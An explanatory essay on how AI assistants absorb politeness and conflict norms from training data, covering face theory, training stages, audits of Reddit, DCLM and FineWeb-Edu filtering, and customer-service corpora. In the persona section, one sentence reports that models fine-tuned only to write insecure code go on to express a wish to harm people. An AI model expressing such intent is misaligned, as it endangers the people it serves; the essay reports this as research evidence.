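# Whose conversational norms AI assistants learn from their training data

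## How a model picks up manners from other people's conversations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. Some of the text they learn from is conversations between people on forums, in comment threads and at help desks, each with its own norms for disagreeing, apologising and saying no. An assistant may pick up much of its manners from these conversations, before anyone rates its replies.

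Suppose a user asks how many days there are between 1 March and 1 June, and the assistant correctly answers 92. The user replies, "Wrong. It's 90." The assistant could stand by its answer in at least three ways. It could thank the user for checking, acknowledge that three months do sound like ninety days, and offer to go through the count month by month. It could joke that the answer would be 90 if March and May each gave up a day. Or it could apologise for an unclear explanation and for making the user check again, and only then mention that the months have 31, 30 and 31 days.

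Which reply is polite depends on who is reading. Haugh (2006), in *Emic Perspectives on the Positive-Negative Politeness Distinction*, compared what mainstream speakers of several languages count as polite. In this account, Americans look for approval and for respect for their freedom to do as they like, and the reply with the thanks and the offer gives them both. Australian talk-show hosts may tease a guest if they do it in a friendly way. Japanese politeness depends on acknowledging the other person's place, meaning the group they belong to or the position they hold, so the apologetic reply would suit a user whom the speaker treats as a superior. The replies fit these norms only roughly, but people with different norms do misread each other. Haugh watched an Australian guest, who was not hungry, decline biscuits with thanks in Chinese. The host took the refusal for proper restraint and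 put biscuits on the guest's plate anyway.

A conversational norm is a community's shared expectation about how to speak to others. It covers politeness, such as how much a speaker cushions a request or a criticism; conflict, including how openly people may disagree and who should back down; and moderation, meaning what gets a speaker ignored, deleted or banned. Moderation is easy to forget because it leaves little behind. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) treat norms as shared rules that a group enforces with sanctions, and point out that the sanctions often carry almost no information. People go quiet or withdraw, and online communities remove a post without explaining why, so a reader of the surviving thread sees people behaving well but doesn't see the rule.

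Wynn and colleagues also tested whether models can work out such rules. They put a newcomer model into a group of models that shared their reasoning only with members who followed a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. Newcomers that had only a memory of earlier rounds mostly failed to find the rule. Newcomers with extra mechanisms for inferring norms did better, but they copied the group's irrelevant quirks along with the rule, even when the experimenters penalised the copying. The experiment tested learning within a conversation rather than in training, so it bears on training only by analogy. Still, a model that imitates a forum faces the same problem, because transcripts rarely show which habits the members would enforce.

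### Face, and a dispute about it

The three replies protect what Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, call face, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on. Ordinary talk constantly threatens both. A refusal threatens the hearer's positive face, as does telling the user that 90 is wrong. A request, such as asking the user to count again, threatens negative face. In this theory, speakers judge how serious a threat is by adding the social distance between the two people, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how large an imposition their culture considers it. The more serious the threat, the more they soften what they say, and if it is serious enough, they say nothing.

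The scheme fits at least some chatbot talk. In *Toward cultural interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan applied it to a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When Roose asked for its internal code name, the chatbot refused but apologized and gave a reason, as Brown and Levinson would expect a considerate speaker to do. Jones and colleagues conclude that the underlying model had picked up much of the social side of language from human text. One transcript of a finished product cannot show at which stage of training the model learned this.

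Critics hold that negative face, the wish for personal territory, is an Anglo-American preoccupation that Brown and Levinson mistook for a human one. Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* sets out the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto's argument from Japanese. A Japanese speaker who remarks that today is Saturday must choose a more or less formal verb form depending on who is listening. Since the remark imposes on nobody, politeness here cannot be a repair for a threat, and Matsumoto concludes that the speaker cares about standing in the right relation to others. Hiraga and Turner (1996), in *Differing perceptions of face in British and Japanese academic settings*, found a similar difference in criticism, suggestions and requests between tutors and students, with the British attending to negative face and the Japanese effacing it.

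Pizziconi nonetheless rejects Matsumoto's conclusion, arguing that Japanese speakers do care about both sides of face and that cultures differ in what counts as losing face and how openly people must attend to it. Chen also defends the theory, arguing that individualism is not unique to Westerners. Haugh would keep the distinction between the two sides but recast it as a tension between connectedness and separateness, which takes a different form in each culture.

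This dispute matters less for judging an assistant than it might seem. Even on Pizziconi's view, a model that hedges every request and always leaves the user a way out has learned one community's way of being polite. That model could do very well on a measure of negative face and still strike a Japanese reader as cold. Only tests in particular languages can settle whether it does.

### Imitation and ranking

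Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process unusually fully because the team's institute releases all its data. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion more, chosen to strengthen particular skills.

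Pretraining produces a base model, which is not yet good at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues the text as if it were a web page, adding other politicians, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

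Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect prompts with a suitable reply to each and train the model to produce those replies. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this as the step at which a model learns to recognise an instruction and respond to it. The model still predicts the next token, as in pretraining, but now in example conversations. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, in which a learner copies an expert without a reward signal.

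In preference optimization, a person or another model instead compares two or more replies to the same prompt and marks which is better. In the classic version, these comparisons train a reward model, a separate network that scores any reply, and the assistant then learns to produce replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. According to Lambert, SFT nudges the model, token by token, towards one specific reply, while preference training works on whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid.

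"Absent explicit feedback" refers to the imitation stages of training, pretraining and SFT. Human judgment still shapes these stages, since moderators deleted some of the text, engineers filtered it, and somebody decided what a good example conversation looks like. The division between imitation and feedback is also not quite clean in practice. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, so their base model has seen assistant-like exchanges before post-training starts. Their fine-tuning data also includes synthetic examples, and if the model that wrote an example had itself learned from ratings, those ratings indirectly influence the new model.

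Lambert gives most of the credit for an assistant's warm tone to preference training, and regards SFT as mainly teaching the question-and-answer format. There is some evidence that SFT affects manners more than Lambert suggests. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits, including impoliteness, through the training of the smaller Olmo 3 model. They had the model write in each trait's style and in the opposite style, and took the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases. Adding that difference back in while the model writes pushes its replies towards the trait. After SFT, the push towards rudeness had less effect, while the pushes towards evil and flattery weakened only with DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the push towards rudeness weakened because of the courteous tone of the example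 conversations. The test measures how easily researchers can push a model into rudeness, not how rude it is when left alone, but it suggests that some of the change in manners happens during SFT, which doesn't use ranked replies.

### Two invented communities

How imitation treats a mixture of norms is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Say that every criticism in a corpus comes from one of two communities. Community A writes 80% of them and softens 90% of its own. Community B writes the other 20% and softens only 20%. The share of softened criticism in the whole corpus is then

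$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

A model that predicts this corpus perfectly, with no clue about which community it is in, gives softening a probability of 76%. The output also depends on temperature, a setting developers choose when they run the model. At temperature $T$, the program raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to one. At $T = 1$, the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$, the program squares them before rescaling, and softening rises to $0.76^2 / (0.76^2 + 0.24^2)$, or about 91%. If the program always picks the most likely option, it softens every time.

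| What the prompt signals | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 91% | 100% |
| Community A | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Community B | 20% | 6% | 0% |

So a model can follow a majority norm more consistently than its training data does, without anyone having preferred that result. (Researchers have measured something similar for majority opinions in real models.) A quarter of the criticism in this corpus is blunt, but a user of the model that always picks the likeliest option would never see any of it. About 95% of the softened criticism ($0.72/0.76$) comes from A, so when the model is tactful, it will nearly always be tactful in A's way.

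The bottom row shows that the model's politeness depends on the prompt. When the prompt makes clear that the conversation is happening in community B, the same model with the same training softens 20% of the time, and a lower temperature exaggerates bluntness instead. Weaker clues produce a blend of the two communities' habits. If the prompt contains a phrase that is four times as common in B as in A, the odds between the communities become even, and the model softens 55% of the time.

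Real systems are unlikely to produce these exact figures, because softening is not one choice between two options and temperature acts on every token. But linguists have argued independently for seeing a corpus as a mixture of communities. Grieve and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that a language model always models the particular variety of language its corpus represents, whether or not the developers know which variety that is. Trott explains in *What "language" is a language model a model of?* that such varieties differ by dialect (who is speaking), register (in what situation) and period. A prompt can contain clues to any of these, and so to the manners that go with them.

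### One character out of many

Users seldom tell an assistant which community it is in, but one influential hypothesis is that post-training supplies this information. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a forum thread or a novel requires some grasp of the people in it. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. In terms of the invented example, post-training works like a permanent clue in the prompt. Example conversations in a certain tone indicate what sort of person is talking, and the model picks up the rest of that person's manners as well.

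Models that developers train only to write insecure code go on to express a wish to harm people. This makes more sense if the model is inferring what kind of character would write such code than if training adds habits one at a time. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 talks about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", presumably because humans wrote most of the explanations it learned from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the internal directions for the traits they studied could already steer the model after 0.22% of pretraining, and that directions from those early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant.

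Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested this idea by inserting short first-person reflections, written to fit a list of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Some models were trained on the reflections from the start and others only near the end. All then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training. The models that had the reflections from the start made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. Their advantage over the others was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model and 19 for a larger one trained on more data. The gains shrank when the fine-tuning conversations did not match the character expressed in the reflections. This is about the best evidence so far that imitating text alone can determine an assistant's values, though tone of voice might behave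 differently.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the hypothesis covers, and they expect that much heavier post-training could weaken it. They also note that a small share of a finished model's internal features have no counterpart in the base model, and that these often involve refusing or responding to false statements. Saying no and correcting someone are central to manners, but they may be the behaviours least shaped by the conversations the assistant read.

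To show that assistants follow a particular community's norms, the evidence has to establish who wrote the conversations in the training data, which norms those conversations carry, which conversations remain after selection, and what the finished model does when a user bluntly tells it that it is wrong. The norms need separate evidence because a count of web pages by country or website reveals little about how the people on them argue. Selection matters because it can change what the model learns without changing how people write. If moderators in the invented example delete half of B's blunt criticism, the softened share of the corpus rises from 76% to about 83%, and a model imitating B softens its criticism a third of the time instead of a fifth.

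## Audits of web corpora: which forum conversations are included and which pages the filters keep

Conversation between people makes up a modest share of the text used to pretrain language models. In one open sample of the web, comment sections and question-and-answer forums made up between about 6% and 15% of the text, depending on which filter researchers applied. The filters also affect what kind of conversation is included. One influential filter keeps the web pages that most resemble a mixture of GPT-4's replies and popular answers on Reddit. An existing assistant's way of talking can therefore affect a new model's pretraining data, well before the new model is trained to converse.

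Researchers who audit a corpus count languages, websites and page formats. These counts are good evidence of how much conversation the corpus contains but weak evidence of how people treat each other in it, because the label "comment section" covers forums with different norms, such as a gardening forum where people are patient and a football message board.

### Reddit in Dolma

Reddit is a website of separate forums called subreddits, each with its own moderators and rules, where members vote posts and comments up or down. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) documented an English corpus of about three trillion tokens, including a part made up entirely of Reddit posts from December 2005 to March 2023. They give the size of that part as 80 billion tokens in one place and 89 billion in another, or roughly 3% of the corpus. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the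 web, supply 81%. The Reddit part is about twenty times the size of the Wikipedia part. Reddit's share is larger by number of documents (377 million out of 4.4 billion, or nearly 9%) because posts are short.

Little is known about who wrote these posts. Dolma records the subreddit and thread of each one, but not the writer's age, sex, education or country. A survey of Reddit's users would only partly help, because Dolma contains only English posts that passed several filters, and people who write long, popular comments may differ a lot from people who mostly read.

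Soldaini and colleagues removed comments shorter than 500 characters (about 80 or 90 words) and opening posts shorter than 400. They also dropped comments with fewer than three votes and anything that moderators had removed. The length filter excludes many polite remarks, such as "Thanks, that fixed it" and "Sorry, I misread you", as well as blunt ones like "Wrong. It's 90." from the earlier example about counting days. The comments that remain are explanations, stories and long arguments. From this part of the corpus, a model learns how Reddit users sound when they have a lot to say, but hardly ever how they briefly concede a point.

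The pretraining mix of Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, has no separate Reddit portion. Ettinger and colleagues built it from web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia. The midtraining data does draw on Reddit posts, but a language model rewrote them as flashcard-style questions and answers, which preserve the information but not the conversation. Pushshift, the archive that supplied the original posts, had already stopped distributing them after Reddit changed its data-access terms.

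### Turning a thread into training text

A Reddit thread is a tree, since each reply to a post can have replies of its own. Language models process text as a single sequence, so developers have to flatten the tree. Soldaini and colleagues compared three ways to do this. None of their tests measured turn-taking, so the last column below is inferred from what each kind of document contains.

| Form | What one training document contains | What it could teach about taking turns |
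|---|---|---|
| Single comments | One comment or one opening post, with no connection to the rest | How people phrase a turn, but not what they were responding to |
| Partial threads | Comments from one thread as a dialogue, up to a set depth, without the opening post | How a reply answers the comment before it |
| Full threads | The opening post and all its comments, with indentation to show who is answering whom | How several people answer the same remark, and where an exchange ends |

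Suppose the question about the days between 1 March and 1 June had appeared on Reddit. One member answers 92, a second insists on 90, and the first defends 92 at length. If the corpus stores each comment as a separate document, the defence may well contain an apology or a joke, but the model can't learn that the apology followed a blunt correction, because the correction is elsewhere in the corpus or missing from it.

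Single comments nonetheless did best when Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on each format and compared their scores on tests of reading, science and common sense. In one test, HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The researchers suspect that the dialogue formats did worse because of their artificial layout or the short, repetitive comments they let in. But people use such comments to thank each other and make up after an argument. None of the tests involved holding a conversation, so single comments could still be the worst format for learning how to take criticism.

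Meta flattened threads differently for OPT, a model it released openly in 2022. It trained OPT on the same Reddit archive but kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut the data by 66%. This preserves the order of turns but skews the sample, because the longest chain is presumably often an argument or a running joke, while a question that the first reply settles politely produces a very short one.

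### Forums in the rest of the web

A corpus without its Reddit part still contains forums, because the general web crawl includes plenty of them. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted the pages in 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl, already cleaned of junk and duplicates, into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats such as news articles, tutorials and spam. Sorting by website would not have helped much, since the sample included 14.7 million sites with no more than a thousand pages each. Meta's Llama 3.1 models labelled about a million pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels sorted the rest.

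"Comment section" covers discussion forums, including Reddit, as well as the comments under news stories and blog posts. Wettig and colleagues merged the two because the models could not reliably distinguish them. "Q&A forum" means sites with an explicit question-and-answer format, such as Quora and Stack Exchange. "Customer support" means pages that an organisation writes for the public, such as troubleshooting guides, rather than help-desk transcripts. The table gives each format's share of the crawl and its share after each of two popular filters, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu.

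| Page format | Cleaned crawl | After the DCLM filter | After the FineWeb-Edu filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 26.0% | 16.2% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 6.9% | 15.2% |

Before either filter, comment sections and Q&A forums together make up 9.1%. If Dolma's web pages had the same composition, they would hold over 200 billion tokens of forum and comment text, more than twice as much as its Reddit part. This is a rough guess because the two teams cleaned their crawls differently, but it suggests that a developer who drops Reddit as a separate source still trains on a lot of forum text.

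The format labels contain some errors. The small classifier agreed with the largest Llama model on about 92% of the pages where the Llama model was confident, but the Llama model was not confident on about a fifth of pages. The labels are accurate enough to show that one filter roughly halves the share of comment sections, but not to draw conclusions from the drop in customer support from 0.8% to 0.6%.

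Routine cleaning can change what conversation looks like in a corpus. Soldaini and colleagues removed paragraphs that did not end in punctuation from Dolma's web pages, a rule that flagged about 23% of all characters. Much of the flagged text was presumably menus and other boilerplate, but casual commenters often leave off the full stop too.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows the text that two programs extracted from the same page of a question-and-answer site about English usage. Both programs kept the notice that somebody had asked the question before, but only one kept the line naming the five members who had marked it as a duplicate. The choice of extraction software can therefore remove one of the few traces that moderation leaves. Li and colleagues used the program that kept the line. They chose it because it ran about eight times faster and the models trained on its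 output scored about as well.

### How the DCLM filter picks pages

DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a testbed for comparing training data. Researchers use the same training recipe and change only the data, so any difference in test scores comes from the choice of pages. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments with it and found that the choice of quality filter mattered a great deal. Other corpora, including the one for Olmo 2, have since built on their benchmark or methods.

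1. They collected 200,000 examples of "high-quality" text. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions and replies that largely consists of conversations with GPT-4. The rest came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Each of these examples joins a question to its top-voted answer, provided that the answer had a score of at least 5 and the question had at least three comments.
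2. They took another 200,000 pages at random from a cleaned web crawl, to stand for ordinary text.
3. They trained a simple classifier, fastText, to tell the two sets apart.
4. They scored every page in the crawl with the classifier and kept the top 10%.

Wettig and colleagues describe the good examples as mostly GPT-4 conversations, but by Li and colleagues' own count OpenHermes supplies only half of them.

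The classifier looks at which words and pairs of neighbouring words a page contains. In effect, each word or pair has a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of the good examples than of ordinary pages. If a page has $n$ words and pairs with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its score is

$$s = \sigma\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\right),$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A phrase such as "good question" could raise a page's score, and the vocabulary of a sales page could lower it. But the score depends on nothing beyond these counts. A thread in which someone patiently corrects a stranger and a thread in which someone humiliates a stranger could score the same, if the explanations in them use similar words.

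Li and colleagues wanted text in the form of instructions and answers, on a wide range of topics. They kept this mixture of examples because the resulting models did well, not because of the examples' manners. On their main set of 22 tests, models trained on the selected pages scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 37.5 when they came from a mixture close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 (Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to). The simple classifier also beat a method in which a language model read each page and judged whether it was informative, well structured and free of harmful content. Human judgments of quality had only limited value for finding good training pages.

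Still, the choice of examples brings in two communities' ideas of a good answer. One is the membership of a single subreddit, which is meant for explaining things simply to someone who doesn't know them. The other is the raters whose judgments OpenAI used as part of GPT-4's training. GPT-4's answers then trained the filter, so the raters' tastes can reach even a base model, through pages written by people who had never heard of GPT-4. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs would pass on phrasing and vocabulary much better than judgment about when to apologise, and nobody has measured how much of either gets through.

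Li and colleagues left out all web pages from 2023 onwards, partly to keep text written by language models out of the corpus, but their filter then selects the human-written pages that read most like such text.

### What filtering does to the conversations

FineWeb-Edu's filter instead selects pages for their educational value. Its developers had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate web pages on this and trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Wettig and colleagues applied both filters to the same 200 billion tokens, each time keeping the top-scoring 30 billion or so, about 15%. The shares in the table imply that the DCLM filter kept around 22% of comment-section text and about half of the text from Q&A forums, while FineWeb-Edu's kept only 8% of comment-section text.

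Even the filter that favours comment sections removes nearly four-fifths of them. FineWeb-Edu's filter also cuts the share of writing about family, friends and relationships from 4.8% in the crawl to 1.3%, while DCLM's leaves it at 4.4%. FineWeb-Edu instead contains a larger share of knowledge articles, which Wettig and colleagues define as objective and neutral in style. A base model trained on it therefore learns from many explanations addressed to no one in particular and comparatively little conversation. One could reasonably expect such a model to have a drier manner, but these experiments tested knowledge and common sense, not tone.

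A filter can change the tone of a corpus without detecting tone. In the invented example of two communities, suppose a filter passes pages from A, the tactful majority, twice as often as pages from B because of their subject matter alone. A's share of the criticism then rises from 80% to 89%, and the softened share of the whole corpus rises from 76% to 82%. Measuring the share of each format can't reveal this shift, because the pages from both communities could all be comment sections.

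Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's proportions of topics and formats but picked the pages within each category at random. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in average test scores but only 35% of DCLM's, which suggests that most of the DCLM filter's benefit comes from picking particular pages rather than particular kinds of page. The comment threads that pass the DCLM filter are therefore probably unlike the ones that don't. Given what the classifier learned from, the threads that pass are likely to contain more explanation, but whether they are also more courteous is an open question. Answering it would mean comparing how people disagree in threads from both sides of the cut-off.

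What counts as quality also depends on the test. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of formats that best suited MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the share of Q&A forums tripled to 2.4%. For HellaSwag, that share fell to 0.5%, and the share of comment sections fell to 4.8%. The proportions might have been different again if developers had tuned the mixture for handling disagreement well. Relatedly, Soldaini and colleagues dislike the term "quality filter" because they consider the criteria behind such filters inherently ideological.

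### Whose websites pass the filters

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, learned more about people than formats reveal by using the pages on which website owners describe themselves. They found 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page. They extracted four things from each of these pages: the site's main topic, whether an individual or an organisation ran the site, the occupations or roles that individuals claimed, and the country the page mentioned most. They then ran one other randomly chosen page from each site through ten filters that developers had used for earlier models. Six filter pages by quality and four by whether they are in English. The ten do not include the DCLM or FineWeb-Edu filters.

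Past developers had used many different cut-offs, so Lucy and colleagues mostly simulated two extremes, keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages or removing only the lowest-scoring 10%. If scores were unrelated to occupation, the first cut-off would keep about 10% of each occupation's pages, and the second would remove about 10%.

The filters scored some groups' pages much higher than others'. One filter, which the developers of an open corpus called the Pile used, scores pages by their resemblance to pages that Reddit users link to. It put 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers' pages in the top tenth, while 31% of home inspectors' pages and around a quarter of estate agents' fell in the bottom tenth. Reddit users therefore influence pretraining through what they link to as well as what they write. Filters trained on other examples favoured other groups. One based on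 Wikipedia articles gave high scores to pages by sopranos and conductors, and the pages it removed most often included those of wedding planners and of women who described themselves as "momma" or "mama".

Subject matter explains much of this, because a classifier trained on Wikipedia gives high scores to the topics Wikipedia covers. Pages from less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower on all five of the quality filters that use a trained model, a small but statistically significant effect. This fits with earlier work by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that GPT-3's filter was more likely to rate high-school newspapers as high quality if they came from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. Personal pages get through this kind of filtering fairly well, and Lucy and colleagues found that the filters mostly favoured individuals over organisations, whose pages tend to be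 shorter and more repetitive. They had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors.

Before any filtering, most of the sites for which Lucy and colleagues could identify a country were American or British. Filtering adds to this regional imbalance. One widely used program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian websites fell into a single low-scoring topic, full of products and equipment. But Asian pages still got the lowest scores from all four language detectors after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length. Some of those pages mix English with another language or include a translation. In others, the detectors misclassified English text because it contained the names of local people, places or products.

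Soldaini and colleagues tested Dolma's language filter on a collection of written and spoken English from nine countries and regions, including India, Singapore and Jamaica, and it correctly accepted every document. This is compatible with the losses that Lucy and colleagues found, because those losses come from stricter cut-offs and from other programs. Dolma's filter rejects a page only if its English score is below 0.5, and every page in AboutMe had already passed that same threshold. The test collection also consists of texts that experts had gathered as English, whereas a real web page from Shanghai may include a paragraph of Chinese.

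Strict language filters are therefore more likely to remove bilingual conversation than text written entirely in Indian or Singaporean English. In communities where people switch languages mid-conversation, switching can be a form of politeness, for instance to soften a refusal or include an older relative. A corpus of almost purely English pages will contain little of this switching.

Soldaini and colleagues also checked whether their filter for hateful and obscene text flags some countries' English more often than others'. They used subreddits for particular places as a stand-in for dialect, and found that the share of comments flagged differed by less than five percentage points between any two places. The check relies on the assumptions that people who post in a country's subreddit live there, and that real rudeness is about equally common everywhere. The second assumption is awkward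 for a study of norms, because communities differ in what they count as rude.

AboutMe is limited as evidence about conversation because it describes the people who own websites. A British hobbyist may run a forum where most of the members are American, and the owner's "about" page doesn't show this. No audit here identifies the speakers in comment sections, where people actually talk to each other.

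### What developers disclose

All these figures come from data that outsiders can inspect. The companies behind the most popular assistants have published much less about theirs. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed what developers had disclosed about models up to 2023. Google reported that the data for its PaLM 2 model included conversations, but not their source or number. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had learned from internet data and from data supplied by other companies. Soldaini and colleagues found almost nothing about the data for Anthropic's Claude. Meta published the full mixture for its first LLaMA model, including 2% from Stack Exchange, but disclosed less about Llama 2, saying little about its sources except that it had not used its own users' data.

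The EU's AI Act requires companies that release new general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template asks them to list the web domains they scraped most heavily and to state whether they trained on users' interactions with their products. The summary can show that a developer used Reddit or its own users' chats, but it does not have to disclose which subreddits the developer took, how it flattened threads into text, or which comments its filters removed. Those choices may affect how a model converses more than the list of domains does.

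## Audits of helper dialogues: customer service, volunteer-written examples and chat logs

Dialogues between a helper and someone who wants help are closer to an assistant's job than comment threads are. Forum members mostly talk to each other as equals, while an assistant always serves the person it is talking to. Public collections of helper dialogues come from customer service, volunteers who wrote examples for training chatbots, and logs of people using existing chatbots. The helper's side matters most because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce replies, not requests. In the big public chat logs, an earlier model wrote that side, so a new model trained on them learns the earlier model's conversational norms, regardless of who the users were.

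### The customer-service corpora

Companies usually keep their service logs private, so researchers have used whatever dialogues they could get. *An Annotated Corpus of Relational Strategies in Customer Service* (Beaver, Freeman and Mueen, 2017) uses requests from the systems of Next IT, a company that built automated agents for other firms. *Linguistic Elements of Engaging Customer Service Discourse on Social Media* (Singh and Rios, 2022) studies public Twitter exchanges between customers and brands. A team at Ghent University in Belgium built two Dutch-language corpora. *EmoTwiCS* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2023) also uses Twitter exchanges. For EmoWOZ-CS, presented in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), the team had students pretend to be a chatbot.

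| Corpus | Size | Industries and place | Customer's side | Helper's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next IT | 6,000 opening requests | Airline, trains and telecoms, with national or international customers | Real customers | Automated agents, whose replies the corpus leaves out |
| Twitter support threads | About 789,000 conversations | 108 brands, including Amazon and Apple | Real customers | Agents answering for the brands |
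| EmoTwiCS | 9,489 dialogues | Telecoms, public transport and aviation in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium | Real customers | Company staff who had to follow company policy |
| EmoWOZ-CS | 2,148 dialogues | Invented cases in aviation, online shopping, travel booking and telecoms, also in Flanders | 179 participants, mostly in their early twenties | Eight students with orders to steer the customer's mood |

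The Next IT corpus shows how customers address a machine. Reviewers marked any text they could delete from a request and still know what the customer wanted, such as greetings, thanks, rants, or the news that a son is graduating. At least one of the four reviewers marked such text in 55% to 77% of single-purpose requests, depending on the industry. The figure was 94% for 2,000 opening posts that Beaver and colleagues collected from TripAdvisor's airline forum, where people were writing to other people. Part of that gap must come from length, since the forum posts were more than four times as long. Commercial agents understood the requests better when the researchers deleted the marked text, including the greetings and thanks.

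EmoWOZ-CS dates from just before the release of ChatGPT. Each participant played a customer in twelve invented situations, while a student answered under a chatbot's name. Without a script, the student had to steer the customer towards a target mood (positive, neutral or negative). Nearly three-quarters of the participants believed they were talking to a machine, or leaned that way. Among those who realised they were talking to a person, some mentioned humour, spelling mistakes and replies that were less formal than they expected from a chatbot. So the stereotype of the stiff, formal chatbot already existed in Flanders before AI assistants became popular.

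For the corpus's English version, a program translated the Dutch into American English, and students then corrected only the serious errors. A model trained on this version would learn how students in Ghent handle a complaint, even though the text is in American English.

### Apologies, thanks and other people's anger

The norms of customer service allow customers, but not staff, to lose their temper. In the EmoTwiCS dialogues where customers showed any emotion, 38% of their tweets expressed annoyance and 8% anger. Labat and colleagues treat the friendliness of employees' replies as part of the job, not as a sign of how the employees feel.

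The two Ghent corpora use similar labels for what the helper does, so they can be roughly compared. Each figure in the table is a share of all labels in that corpus. The EmoWOZ-CS shares are recalculated from the published counts.

| What the helper does | Staff on Twitter (EmoTwiCS) | Students posing as a chatbot (EmoWOZ-CS) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains | 36.9% | 23.9% |
| Offers help through another channel | 19.0% | 3.0% |
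| Asks for information | 12.9% | 22.4% |
| Is cheerful | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Shows empathy | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| Apologises | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Thanks the customer | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Replies badly (irony, misunderstanding, refusal to cooperate) | No such label | 17.8% |
| Other | 2.0% | 14.4% |

Most of what helpers do is practical. Apologies account for about one in eighteen of the labels for real Flemish service staff, even though the annotators labelled only dialogues in which a customer was emotional. The students apologised even less, but they were told to end a third of their conversations badly, so they are a poor guide to ordinary service. An assistant that opens every second reply with an apology is therefore not copying the Flemish staff.

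Apologies don't seem to work especially well either. In EmoWOZ-CS, gratitude made up 24% of the emotions in customers' next messages after an apology, compared with 35% after an explanation. This may be because helpers apologise when things have already gone wrong. But Singh and Rios cite a study of call centres in which phrases like "I'm sorry" also helped less than attentive replies did. A model that imitates service staff copies how often they apologise in a given situation, whether or not apologising helps.

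Of the EmoTwiCS dialogues that named a cause, about three-quarters concerned breakdowns, badly designed websites and apps, employees' conduct, or delays. In most of these cases the company probably did have something to apologise for. The user who insists that there are 90 days between 1 March and 1 June is also unhappy, but in that case the assistant was right. If a model has learned that displeased users have usually suffered some failure, it could easily apologise to this user too.

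Thanking someone is partly a convention. In EmoWOZ-CS, outside annotators agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed gratitude. But when Labat and colleagues asked participants to label their own messages, the participants reported no gratitude in many of the messages where annotators saw it. The annotators had probably relied on the words "thank you", which customers write whether or not they feel grateful, and a language model learns from the same words.

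Conversations in the Twitter corpora also tend to end early. About two-thirds of the EmoTwiCS dialogues consist of one tweet from the customer and one from the company. In the corpus that Singh and Rios used, customers never answered the brand's first reply in about 77% of conversations. Companies prefer to move complaints into private messages, and the Flemish staff offered help elsewhere particularly often after an angry, annoyed or disappointed tweet. The public text therefore often omits the part where somebody calms the customer down.

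Twitter data probably overstate customers' anger as well. Negative emotions were more than twice as common as positive ones in EmoTwiCS, but the two were about equally common in an earlier study of a French live-chat service.

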